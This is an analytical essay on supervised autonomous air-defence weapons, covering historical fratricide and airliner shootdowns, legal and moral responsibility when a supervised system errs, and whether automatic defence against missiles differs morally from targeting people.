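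The unit had a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. According to Iranian investigators, the crew had moved it and failed to realign it with north. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message did not get through. The rules then required him to hold fire, but he fired, and fired again about half a minute later.

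An Iranian commander said that the operator had ten seconds to decide. That would hardly have been enough time to discover an alignment error, but the crew could have found it at any point after moving the vehicle. A Canadian review published in 2021 found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but strongly criticised Iran for leaving its airspace open to civilian flights that night. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers regardless of how the crew performed.

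The rule requiring the operator to wait for permission was a sensible safeguard, but it failed because he did not follow it. Engineers could have prevented the launcher from firing without a signal from the command centre. But the launcher would then have been unable to defend anything if the radio link was lost, and crews expect to lose radio contact in a war.

### Guns in automatic mode

None of the accidents described so far involved a Phalanx or a similar gun. The known Phalanx accidents killed far fewer people, but they are closer to the situation that supervised autonomy is meant for.

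On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile towards a group of allied ships. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett, two or three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun locked on to the chaff and opened fire. Four rounds hit Missouri but injured nobody. A British destroyer shot down the Silkworm. Jarrett's crew had almost no chance to veto the burst. They could have prevented it by blocking fire in Missouri's direction, but the safe directions for firing may change quickly as ships in a formation move.

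During an exercise in October 1989, the American ship El Paso used its Phalanx to hit a target drone, and the gun fired again at the wreckage as it fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. The first engagement was correct, so a supervisor who had checked the target carefully would have let it proceed. The danger arose a few seconds later, when the gun still treated the wreckage as a target and another ship was behind the debris.

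On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the plane was out of the gun's range, and the gun locked on to the plane instead of the target. Both crew members ejected safely. The officer controlled when the gun fired but not which object it locked on to, and a person in that position has to know about everything the gun might detect at that moment.

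In these three cases, the guns applied their criteria to chaff, debris and a friendly plane in the wrong place, none of which their crews had considered. Better supervision at the console would probably have helped only in Yugiri's case, where the officer could have waited. In the other two, the useful controls were those that crews set up beforehand, such as no-fire sectors and a minimum distance between ships.

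### How the operator's job has changed

*Meaning-less Human Control*, by Bode and Watts, looks for a pattern across such failures. It combines their catalogue of 28 air defence systems with a closer study of four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. The five cases were Iran Air 655, Ukraine International 752, the two Patriot shootings, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

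Bode and Watts conclude that automation changed the operator's job from active control to passive supervision. As machines took over detecting, tracking and ranking targets, operators had less to do in each engagement, but their remaining task became harder. They had to judge a complex system's output within seconds, often without the information they needed. Bode and Watts call this role "minimal but impossibly complex" and argue that militaries are unintentionally setting operators up to fail. They think stringent training is necessary but will not solve the problem.

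Hawley reached a similar view of Patriot from inside the Army, which strengthens the finding for that system. The Gettysburg incident, which Bode and Watts could not have known about, partly fits the finding. The crew had to judge both what the tracks were and whether several linked systems were working. But the Navy's investigators also found skipped procedures and a lack of joint training, which a navy can fix without reversing automation.

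Their other cases support the conclusion less consistently. The crew of the Vincennes had plenty to do, perhaps too much. The Tor operator was apparently misled by a vehicle that his own unit had set up badly. The people who fired the Buk at Flight 17 have never given a public account of what they saw, so it is hard to know how much the machine influenced them.

A more basic limit of the method is that Bode and Watts chose cases where something had gone wrong, partly because inquiries had made more information public about them than about ordinary operations. Such cases can show how supervision fails, but not how often, or whether operators of older, less automated systems did any better. To establish that automation made people worse at the job, one would want to compare crews who faced similar threats with different equipment.

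The catalogue does not record what operators do, so it cannot fill this gap. Watts has urged the British government to publish more about how people work with such weapons. He cites as a precedent an American presentation to the Geneva talks that explained which C-RAM functions were automatic and what the crew did. If other governments did the same, researchers could at least compare the roles intended for operators.

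### What the record leaves out

The table sorts the accidents by who or what started the firing. "Time" means the time available for the decision, where reported.

| | What began the firing | Time | What the weapon hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain's order | Under 5 minutes | Airliner |
| El Paso, 1989 | Gun re-engaged by itself | Seconds | Debris, then a friendly ship |
| Jarrett, 1991 | Gun in automatic mode | Seconds | Chaff, then a friendly ship |
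| Yugiri, 1996 | Officer's order; gun picked the object | Not urgent | Friendly aircraft |
| Patriot, 23 March 2003 | Crew's decision | About 1 minute | Friendly aircraft |
| Patriot, 2 April 2003 | Automatic mode, after an order to ready launchers | No figure | Friendly aircraft |
| Tor, 2020 | Operator's decision | 10 seconds, by one account | Airliner |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain's order | No figure | Friendly aircraft |

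In each of the two airliner cases, which account for 466 of the 470 deaths in the table, a person decided to fire. Requiring human approval for each shot would not have prevented either. This weakens the common assumption that a weapon becomes safe when a person moves from supervising it (*on* the loop) to approving each shot (*in* the loop).

The table does not show that automatic fire is safer, though. Crews use it less often, mostly at short range and against fast objects, and they have good reason to switch it off when airliners are near. The weapons also differ. Aegis, Patriot and Tor can all attack aircraft, and their crews were expecting aircraft or missiles when they made their mistakes. A C-RAM gun that fires only at objects on a shell's trajectory has fewer ways to make the same error.

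Successful interceptions are mostly missing from the public record, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the accidents. The few partial counts allow only limited conclusions. According to Brian Hall, C-RAM had defeated hundreds of attacks by 2016 with no reported collateral damage. By a standard statistical rule, if no errors occur in *n* independent trials, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If C-RAM had 300 engagements without an error, that limit would be about 1 percent.

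In the previous section's invented table, the worse machine made 10 wrong engagements per 1,000, an error rate of 1 percent, and the better machine made one. C-RAM's record is consistent with either rate, and it would take about 3,000 clean engagements to rule out a rate above the lower one. Even that would assume that harmless objects, such as stray helicopters, came near the gun about as often during those engagements as they would in future, because a record without such encounters doesn't show how the battery would treat them.

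Supervisors' successes are even harder to count. When an operator stops a gun from firing at an airliner, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. Mistakenly stopping a gun from firing at a real missile can also go unnoticed, because the missile may miss anyway. Gettysburg's crew may have successfully vetoed firing at the third fighter, but the Navy's released investigation is heavily redacted, and the published accounts do not explain why the crew held fire.

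Navies could collect much of this evidence without waiting for more accidents. Aegis recorded the Iran Air flight accurately enough for investigators to reconstruct it second by second, and ships could keep similar records of every engagement that a crew stopped or nearly stopped. In exercises, instructors could add simulated airliners to simulated missile raids without warning the operators, then publish how many airliners and how many missiles the crew let the gun fire at.

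## Who is responsible when a supervised system errs

Suppose a gun that defends an air base against drones and rockets shoots down a civilian light aircraft, killing the pilot and a passenger. Two states are at war, and both are parties to Additional Protocol I. That morning the base commander put the gun in automatic mode and lowered its minimum target speed so that it could engage slow drones. The aircraft, from a nearby flying school, had left its planned route to avoid a storm. It came over a ridge 1,740 metres from the gun, heading for the base at 60 metres per second. The gun opens fire at 1,500 metres, so the operator had four seconds to stop it but did not.

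Victims' families may want a conviction, an explanation or compensation. Different bodies of law govern these, and getting one does not guarantee the others.

### The operator

To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor must normally prove intent and knowledge under Article 30 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The operator did not mean to hit a civilian aircraft and had no time to learn that the gun was about to hit one.

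Additional Protocol I sets a lower standard of intent than the ICC's Rome Statute. At the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting, the law professor Paola Gaeta pointed out that Article 85 of the Protocol covers "wilful" attacks on civilians, which states must criminalize in their own law. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilful" to include indirect intent, where the accused accepted the risk of the prohibited result. National courts can therefore convict in some cases where the ICC could not.

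Even this standard does not fit an operator who failed to react within four seconds, though it might fit one who recognised the aircraft and let the gun fire anyway. The army could still discipline the first operator for inattention, but it would have to show that an attentive person could have reacted in time.

### The commander

Gaeta regards the commander as the closest human link to the attack when a machine selects the target. Causation is easy to prove, because the gun would not have fired if the commander had left it switched off. The commander's state of mind is again hard to prove.

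If civilian aircraft meet the gun's firing criteria once in every 2,000 hours, the invented rate used earlier, a gun left in automatic mode for 30 days has about a 30 percent chance of at least one such encounter. That risk is serious, but it is too low to say the commander knew an encounter would happen. Over a year the chance is about 99 percent. A commander who knew that figure and left the gun on would find it hard to deny knowing, though a court might doubt that near-certainty about some unknown aircraft amounts to intending an attack on civilians.

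Indirect intent could cover a commander who knew of the 30 percent risk and accepted it, but the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges wrote in the Blaškić case that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" (quoted in Malik, Nayak and colleagues, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, 2026). A commander who had never heard of the flying school accepted no risk to its aircraft. Not knowing about the school may be negligent, but negligence alone is generally not a war crime.

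Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, Article 28 of the *Rome Statute* makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. The article requires a crime by the commander's forces, so it does not apply in this case, even though "should have known" seems to suit a careless commander. There is no such crime because the operator has not committed one and a gun cannot.

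Malik and colleagues, who write about autonomous cyber weapons, add that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs. A commander who kept the same settings after the system hit one aircraft in error could not use that excuse again, and would be much easier to prosecute if it hit a second.

A commander can also breach IHL without committing a war crime, as the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains. Lowering the system's speed threshold without checking what aircraft fly nearby looks like a failure to take feasible precautions. The commander might lose the post, and the state might have to pay compensation.

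### The people who built and approved the gun

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, normally in a manual, and whoever operates it as specified takes over responsibility for the results. For example, you are to blame if you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes.

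If the makers warned in the manual that the gun would engage light aircraft at the lower speed setting, the commander took on that risk. Sparrow (2007) similarly argues in *Killer Robots* that makers who disclose a limitation are no longer responsible for it. If the makers promised in the manual that the gun would never fire at an aircraft with a working transponder, and a software fault made it do so, the makers are to blame. Officials who knew of the fault from tests and approved the gun anyway may be more to blame than anyone at the base.

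Few of these people are likely to appear in court. Gaeta notes that a programmer is often distant from the attack. Civil claims can fail too. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, American courts dismissed the families' claims against companies that made the ship's weapon system.

### The state

An army is an organ of the state, so its conduct legally counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues stress that this follows from Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility. Lawyers often turn instead to Article 8, which concerns groups outside the state. Article 8 requires proof that the state effectively controlled the particular operation, which is unnecessary when the weapon belongs to the state's own army.

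Gaeta argues that there is no responsibility gap for states, because state responsibility requires neither a guilty mind nor a guilty individual. A state can avoid responsibility by proving force majeure, but an ordinary malfunction would not qualify. The state would have to show that the incident was completely unexpected and that no reasonable precaution could have prevented it. Otherwise it owes full reparation, including compensation, which gives it a reason to buy safer weapons.

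This is a good answer to broad claims such as the one in JURIST's July 2026 commentary *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* that the law on who bears responsibility "has not caught up". But a state is responsible only if it breached an obligation, and IHL requires feasible precautions, not perfect results. If the commander did everything feasible and the gun still hit the aircraft, the state may owe the victims nothing. Claims under these rules also run mainly between states, so they do little for victims who are the defending state's own citizens. Their families would need to use national or human rights law.

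Governments sometimes compensate victims without accepting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iran Air victims. Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state, rather than an individual, liable for harm caused by autonomous weapons. If such a rule required no proof of fault, it would cover harm that occurred even though everyone was careful.

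Small changes to the example change who is responsible:

| Changed fact | Who is responsible | Likely basis |
|---|---|---|
| The operator heard the pilot's distress call, recognised the aircraft and let the gun fire | Operator and state | Wilful attack on civilians |
| The commander knew that training flights crossed the ridge every day | Commander and state | Failure to take feasible precautions; possibly indirect intent |
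| Officials hid tests in which the gun had fired at light aircraft | Officials and state | National criminal or disciplinary law; failure to take feasible precautions |
| The government had closed the airspace, and nobody had reason to expect a flight | Probably nobody | No breach |

### The responsibility gap

The last row describes deaths for which the law blames nobody. Matthias and Sparrow make the stronger claim that, for some machines, it would be unfair to blame anyone. Their combined argument has four premises and two conclusions:

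1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice.
2. Nobody has such control over a sufficiently autonomous machine, because its makers cannot predict its decisions and its commander does not determine them.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either. Responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
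4. So nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the deaths it causes.
5. In a just war, it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death.
6. So it is wrong to use a weapon that typically causes deaths for which nobody is responsible.

The two mostly agree on the first three premises, and the fifth is Sparrow's. He thinks an army owes even its enemies this much respect, and that killing them with nobody answerable treats them like vermin. The word "typically" matters because he accepts that freak accidents happen in any war.

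The second premise is false for the gun in the example, because the gun only applied limits that people had set. Matthias says that people can inspect every line of a conventional program, so its errors are always the programmer's. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts that a shell may land in the wrong place.

Anyone who lowers the speed limit can foresee that the gun may fire at light aircraft, even though the commander could not have foreseen this particular one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) states that civil law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. That seems a sensible moral standard too.

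Machine learning makes the argument more plausible. Suppose the army had added a camera and a neural network to tell drones from aircraft. Engineers trained the network, tested it and then stopped it from learning further. It classified 99.9 percent of the test images correctly, but mistook this aircraft, seen against storm clouds, for a drone. Matthias points out that people cannot read what a neural network has learned and can only test it. He thinks performance statistics do not settle who is responsible.

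Sparrow dismisses statistics too quickly. Gunners also have only statistics about where the next shell will land, and he is willing to hold them responsible. But a shell scatters in much the same way in battle as on the test range, while an error rate measured under clear skies is a poor guide to performance in storms. Testers who never tried bad weather are to blame if the system fails in it, as is a commander who ignored a warning about it. If everyone tested sensibly and the network failed for a reason nobody could have suspected, nobody is to blame. Ordinary machines occasionally fail like this too, and Matthias accepts that society then shares the loss.

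A network that keeps learning at the base is closest to the case in the second premise, because the system that fires in the third week is no longer the one the testers approved. Even then, somebody decided to let it keep learning. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes a similar reply to Sparrow, arguing that the commander had control because the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon.

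The first premise, however, requires knowledge as well as choice. If a stranger has secretly wired your light switch to a bomb, you choose to press the switch but are not to blame for the explosion. The reply therefore works only if the commander knew what might happen or should have found out. Even then, it does not make the commander guilty of everything that follows. Blame can match the risk the commander took, in which case another commander who chose the same settings but was lucky deserves the same criticism.

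Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but cannot bear full responsibility. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because most people blame the adults who send children to fight, and recruiting young children is itself a war crime. Deploying a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict might likewise be a wrong for which someone is responsible, whatever the weapon then does. Sparrow later took a less sweeping position in *Robots and respect* (2016), arguing that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in specific settings.

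*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can absorb it "deflationists". The deflationists are right about a gun with fixed rules and probably right about a well-tested network that has stopped learning. It is much less clear that they are right about a network that learns in the field.

### The moral crumple zone

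Even when people are at fault, the public may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. It comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Such blame protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Two of the pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. French investigators found several causes, including poor training and poor feedback from the controls, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified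 time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault.

An army could create the same trap by approving a gun on the grounds that a supervisor can stop it. In the example, the gun and its stop button both worked as specified, so only the operator appears to have failed.

A self-driving Uber car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and was the only person convicted.

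Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see that anything was wrong, and the blame went to the manufacturer. An operator with a weak veto may therefore get more blame than one with no veto, because people can say that the operator could have pressed the button.

Elish studied perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. A few well-known accidents also cannot show how common the pattern is. *The Accountability Horizon* cites research by Noh in which ordinary people divided responsibility among the humans and machines involved. Military inquiries can also examine causes beyond the operator's actions, as the British inquiry did after a Patriot battery destroyed a Tornado jet.

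Even without an operator in this example, the commander would have chosen the speed limit, officials would have approved the gun, and the state would answer for both, so the operator fills no gap in responsibility. Adding an operator who could not have saved the aircraft provides another person to blame. The operator's presence may also hide the real decision, the choice of speed limit, if investigators look only at what happened at the console. An operator with 40 seconds and a radio link to the control tower would have had a real chance to prevent the deaths and would share responsibility for failing to do so.

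### Putting the decision on record

If the decisions that matter come before the attack, investigators need a record of them. Devitt's advance control directive could provide one. It would describe the system, its intended operating conditions, the missions and limits the commander has authorised, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also distinguish functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised, and specify what data the system must keep for later review.

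Many experts could contribute, but Devitt wants specific people to answer for the result. The commander would sign the directive, and more senior commanders would have to understand it and accept ultimate responsibility. This fits the GGE chair's call for a responsible chain of command. In the example, the directive would show why the commander lowered the speed limit and what the commander knew about local flights.

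A signature can also mislead about who is responsible. Devitt holds that commanders are not morally responsible if someone gave them partial information to serve an agenda, so the record has to include what they were told. Devitt also expects armies to build up libraries of documents for each system. That would save work, but tired staff could copy last month's directive without checking whether a flying school had since opened nearby. And if the defence ministry supplies only a gun that cannot tell drones from aircraft, a commander under daily attack has little choice but to sign, and then takes the blame if the gun hits an aircraft.

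Software could enforce part of the directive. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI system to an identified legal person and checking its machine-readable authority whenever it acts. A gun built this way could leave automatic mode when its directive expired. The register would prove who had given permission, but not whether that person understood the risks.

A directive would be fairer if it required the officials who approved the gun to sign a list of its known faults, so that an inquiry could tell what they passed on to the commander. It should also state how much warning an operator needs to stop an engagement. If it said 15 seconds, an inquiry into a four-second engagement would have to start with the people who set up the gun.

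## Whether defence against objects is morally different

Many people who want to ban autonomous weapons would still let a ship's gun shoot down a missile by itself. In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) calls for a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed to target people and strictly limits the rest. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who belong to a committee that campaigns for robot arms control, would let states exempt defensive systems like this gun. Allowing these guns is hard to reconcile with the objection that machines should not decide when to use force.

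Five facts about interception might justify the exception. The target is an object, the use is defensive, the setting is narrow and predictable, no person could act in time, and firing saves lives. All five are usually true when a Phalanx shoots at a missile over open sea, so this case cannot show which of them matter. A more useful test is a weapon for which one of the five is true and most of the others are not.

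### Testing the reasons one at a time

A drone that searches a city by itself for parked army lorries targets only objects, but there may be a driver asleep in the cab or a family walking past. The ICRC's 2018 ethics report points out that weapons aimed at objects can kill people inside or near them, and suggests that this danger might limit the use of such weapons too. The moral case for treating missiles differently therefore also depends on the absence of people. A missile has nobody in it, and at sea there is rarely anyone nearby except the crew it is about to hit.

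Anti-personnel mines are a good test of the second reason. Armies often lay them to protect their own positions, and a minefield harms nobody who stays out of it, yet many states have banned them. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) treats that ban as a precedent for prohibiting other sensor-based weapons that target people. But the public seems to give defence some weight. The ICRC report describes a 2015 survey of 1,000 people from 49 countries, in which 67 percent wanted to ban every type of autonomous weapon and 85 percent opposed their use for offensive purposes, so nearly a fifth of respondents may have objected only to offensive use.

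An army could also make the setting predictable by fencing off a strip of land and removing the civilians, then let a machine shoot every soldier who enters. As the ICRC report observes, a weapon can be very reliable at attacking combatants and still raise concerns about human agency and dignity. Maya Brehm argues in Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) that clearing the area may also leave people who stray into it having to show that they are not targets, when the attacker should have to establish that they are.

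Speed justifies even less by itself. A gun that fired at every muzzle flash within a fifth of a second would be too fast for anyone to supervise, and it might kill a child with a firework. The lack of time explains why a person cannot take the shot, but it does not show that the shot should be taken. Armies also create some of the time pressure themselves. If two sides automate their weapons against each other, each can say that the other has left it no time for human decisions.

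The remaining possible justification is that these systems save lives. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could one day respect the laws of war better than soldiers do. If saving lives were enough, opponents of autonomous weapons would have to accept robot infantry once tests proved him right, and most would not. Sparrow replies that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse it by pointing out that other soldiers kill three.

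The exception depends on several reasons together. Firing can save lives, and the machine is allowed to do it because a person would have too little time. If the target is uncrewed and the sky around it is clear, firing wrongs and endangers few people. Once those conditions hold, calling the weapon defensive adds very little to the justification.

### The dignity argument

The main argument for treating objects differently from people is about human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a Geneva meeting in 2016 that if machines determine when to use force against people, those people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons" (quoted by the ICRC). Asaro calls for a ban partly to preserve human dignity, and his due process argument also depends on a person considering each case. Human Rights Watch makes a dignity argument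 too when it objects that machines cannot understand the value of a life. In a joint appeal in October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" (quoted in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

These writers phrase the argument differently, but it has roughly these steps:

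1. Every person has a worth that does not depend on how useful they are or which side they fight for.
2. Anyone who kills a person must at least consider them as someone with that worth, and be able to decide against killing them.
3. A machine cannot do this, and the officer who switched it on earlier did not know whom it would kill.
4. So it is wrong to let a machine select people to kill, even if they are lawful targets whom a soldier could have shot.

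A soldier may decide not to fire at a lawful target, perhaps because the man is half dressed and running away, whereas a machine fires when the target matches its criteria. According to the ICRC report, if a machine kills someone this way, people can explain what caused the death but may be unable to give a moral reason for it.

None of this applies to a missile, which is not alive and has no worth of this kind. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* raises a second concern, that people who delegate life-and-death decisions to machines diminish their own moral agency. But a sailor who lets a gun fire at a missile has not delegated a decision about whether a person should die.

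If the object turns out to be an airliner, the sailor may have accidentally delegated the decision to kill people. The roboticist Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn, who defend the dignity argument, distinguish between a machine that kills someone accidentally and one programmed to kill a human. On their view, the passengers would be victims of an accident. Someone may have wronged them through carelessness, but a crew that carelessly approved the same shot by hand would have wronged them just as much.

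### Doubts about dignity, even for people

Several philosophers think the dignity argument fails even when the target is a person. Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, argued in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog that if dignity comes from our ability to make our own choices, every weapon that kills us violates it equally, and a robot is no worse than an air strike. She also argued that if dignity is a high rank all humans share, and being killed by something of lower rank is an insult, then dying of a virus would violate our dignity too. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, says that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

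Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but notes that other weapons and technologies do too. She advises opponents to use several kinds of objection instead of relying on dignity. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* questions whether dehumanising war would be bad, since machines feel none of the anger and desire for revenge that lead to war crimes.

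Sparrow tries to rescue the argument and acknowledges its difficulties. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war we must relate to an enemy as one person to another. If a robot does the killing, that relationship seems to be missing. But the robot may be only a tool of the officer who sends it. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who will die either, and few people think this makes the launch disrespectful in itself.

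Sparrow's solution is to treat respect as partly a matter of convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a serious wrong because of what it expresses, even though the dead soldier doesn't suffer and societies have differed over what counts as mutilation. Sparrow takes public hostility to killer robots as evidence that most people see death by robot in a similar way, as treating a person like vermin. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reply that the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones is illusory, and that sending a robot is consistent with respect if it would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would.

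Pop's objection is a good one against arguments based on autonomy alone. The second step also requires more consideration than most soldiers give, because a gunner shelling a trench does not consider each man in it. Sparrow's version avoids both problems, but it depends on public attitudes that could change as people get used to the weapons.

The case for treating missiles differently from people does not depend on whether the dignity argument is sound. That argument would apply only to people, and even without it there is a practical difference. A missile remains a lawful target until it explodes, but the ICRC (2026) warns that a person's legal protection can change rapidly before a strike. A fighter may drop his weapon or collapse from a wound in the seconds before the machine fires, and its sensors may not detect the change.

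### A duty to use the faster system

If automatic fire at missiles wrongs nobody and saves lives, a state may be obliged to use it, because a government owes protection to the people it governs and the sailors it sends to sea. When an attack is too fast or too large for a crew to approve each shot, requiring approval means letting some of those people die. In its 2018 report, the ICRC is sceptical of this argument for autonomous weapons in general, since remote control also keeps soldiers out of danger. It allows a possible exception for missile and close-in air defence, where people cannot respond quickly enough.

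A hypothetical example illustrates when such a duty would apply. Twenty rockets are heading for a town, and each one that lands kills 0.5 people on average. If the crew approves each shot, the battery stops 12 of them. In automatic mode it stops 18, saving three more people on average. Automatic mode also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people on board, or 0.15 expected deaths.

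Many moral philosophers would object to comparing only the numbers, three and 0.15, because the state would kill the passengers but only fail to save the residents, and most people think killing is worse. In this example, though, someone would have to think it 20 times worse before the slower mode was preferable. If only two rockets were in the air, the crew could probably stop them by hand, and the duty would disappear. At most, a state has a duty to switch modes as the threat changes, which is roughly what the IHL rule on precautions already requires.

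It also matters who bears the risk. Residents of the town benefit from the battery and also risk being hit by its debris, but the airline passengers gain nothing from it. The contrast is sharper on a warship, because sailors have accepted some danger as part of their job and passing civilians have not. A captain who switches to automatic fire to protect the crew shifts some of the danger from the crew to those civilians.

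Supporters might answer that the residents would agree to automatic fire if asked. Sparrow discusses a similar claim about drone strikes, that civilians in Pakistan preferred them to attacks by the Pakistani army. He replies that people do not consent freely when the side asking them is also threatening something worse. This objection is weaker for missile defence, because the residents' own government would be asking and somebody else is firing the rockets. But nobody has asked the passengers, or the people across the border on whom debris may fall.

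The duty is to protect people, and a government can also do this by building shelters, buying longer-range radars that give the crew more time, or closing the airspace. Closing the airspace would remove most of the 0.15 expected deaths in the example. A government that cites its duty to protect to justify automatic fire, but leaves airliners in the sky, has fulfilled only part of the duty.

### Moving the target by steps

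An army that trusts a battery against rockets will be tempted to use it against other targets. The table lists five targets, ordered by how far they are from the easy case. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| | Rocket heading for homes | Armed drone over a town | Crewed attack aircraft | Crew beside a rocket launcher | Person walking towards a base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in or at the target | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
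| Defensive use | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only against later rockets | Only if the person is a threat |
| Predictable setting | Mostly | Less so | Depends on air traffic | No | Only in a closed area |
| No time for a person to act | Often | Only in a swarm | Rarely at long range | Rarely | Rarely |
| Firing saves lives | Yes | Usually | Often | Perhaps, later | Unknown |

Like a rocket, a drone carries no people, so the dignity argument still does not apply. The practical reasons for firing without human approval are weaker than they are for rockets. The crew has 67 seconds if a small drone flying at 30 metres per second is first seen at 3 kilometres and engaged at 1 kilometre, which is plenty of time to look at a camera image. If 20 drones arrive together, the crew has about three seconds for each, and the argument from speed applies again. Even then, a person may have time to look at the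 swarm as a whole and approve firing at all of it. A drone that is only filming threatens nobody at that moment, so shooting it down may save no lives.

Guns that shoot at drones also have to fire low. A gun aimed at a rocket 1,000 metres up and 1,000 metres away points up at 45 degrees, so 200 metres from the muzzle its line of fire is 200 metres above the ground. If the target is a drone at the same distance but only 100 metres up, the line of fire at that point is 20 metres above the ground, lower than many blocks of flats. Rounds that miss fly on over the rooftops. Ammunition that destroys itself in the air reduces the danger, but fragments still fall on the streets, along with a drone that may be carrying explosives.

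A counter-drone gun in a town is harder to justify than a Phalanx at sea, although both shoot only at uncrewed objects. An army usually has no good reason to let the gun fire at a single slow drone without approval. If a jammer or a net would stop the drone, the army may have no good reason to fire at all.

The word "object" is misleading when applied to a crewed aircraft. Brehm describes a German army paper of October 2019 that raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons intended mainly for use against persons, but excluded those intended mainly for use against objects such as projectiles, aerial vehicles, tanks and ships. That puts a missile in the same category as a crewed tank, even though the tank's crew may be trying to surrender. Sparrow notes that a crippled warship that is no longer a threat may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. If it is wrong for a machine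 to select a soldier on foot, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable for it to select a pilot in an aircraft.

A pilot diving on a ship is as dangerous as a missile, and the sailors may kill the pilot to save themselves. This does not by itself justify automatic fire, because someone first has to establish that the aircraft is attacking. The captain of the Vincennes thought he was under attack when he shot down an airliner. Aircraft are usually visible for minutes rather than seconds, so a navy loses little by requiring a person to approve the shot, except perhaps when an aircraft appears suddenly at short range.

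The radar track that predicts where a rocket will land also shows roughly where it came from. An army could connect the radar to its own artillery, shell the launch site automatically, and describe this as part of the same defence. Sparrow counts counter-artillery operations among those in which machines can fairly easily tell military equipment from civilian. But the track gives only a position, and the launcher may be in a schoolyard. Shelling the crew also does not stop the rocket already in the air. If someone takes a minute to check a map first, the launcher may drive away and the army may lose its target, but the delay does not cost a life at that moment.

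A person walking towards a base differs most from the original case. At 1.5 metres per second, the person takes over three minutes to cover 300 metres, so the guards have time to shout a warning. The person may be an attacker, a lost farmer or a deserter trying to surrender. According to the ICRC's 2018 report, some sentry guns reportedly had automatic modes, but as far as the organisation knew, every sentry gun in service needed a person to authorise the shot. A sentry gun is as defensive as a Phalanx, so if being defensive justified automatic fire, armies should have been equally comfortable with it for both.

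The dignity argument starts to apply when the target is a crewed aircraft, but the practical case is already weaker when the target is a drone. A rule that only separates people from objects would not reflect that difference.

### Defence that protects an attack

"Defensive" describes how someone uses a weapon. The ICRC report notes the concern that armies may introduce a weapon for defence and later use it to attack. Whether firing a Phalanx at small boats is defensive depends on whether the boats are attacking the ship or fleeing.

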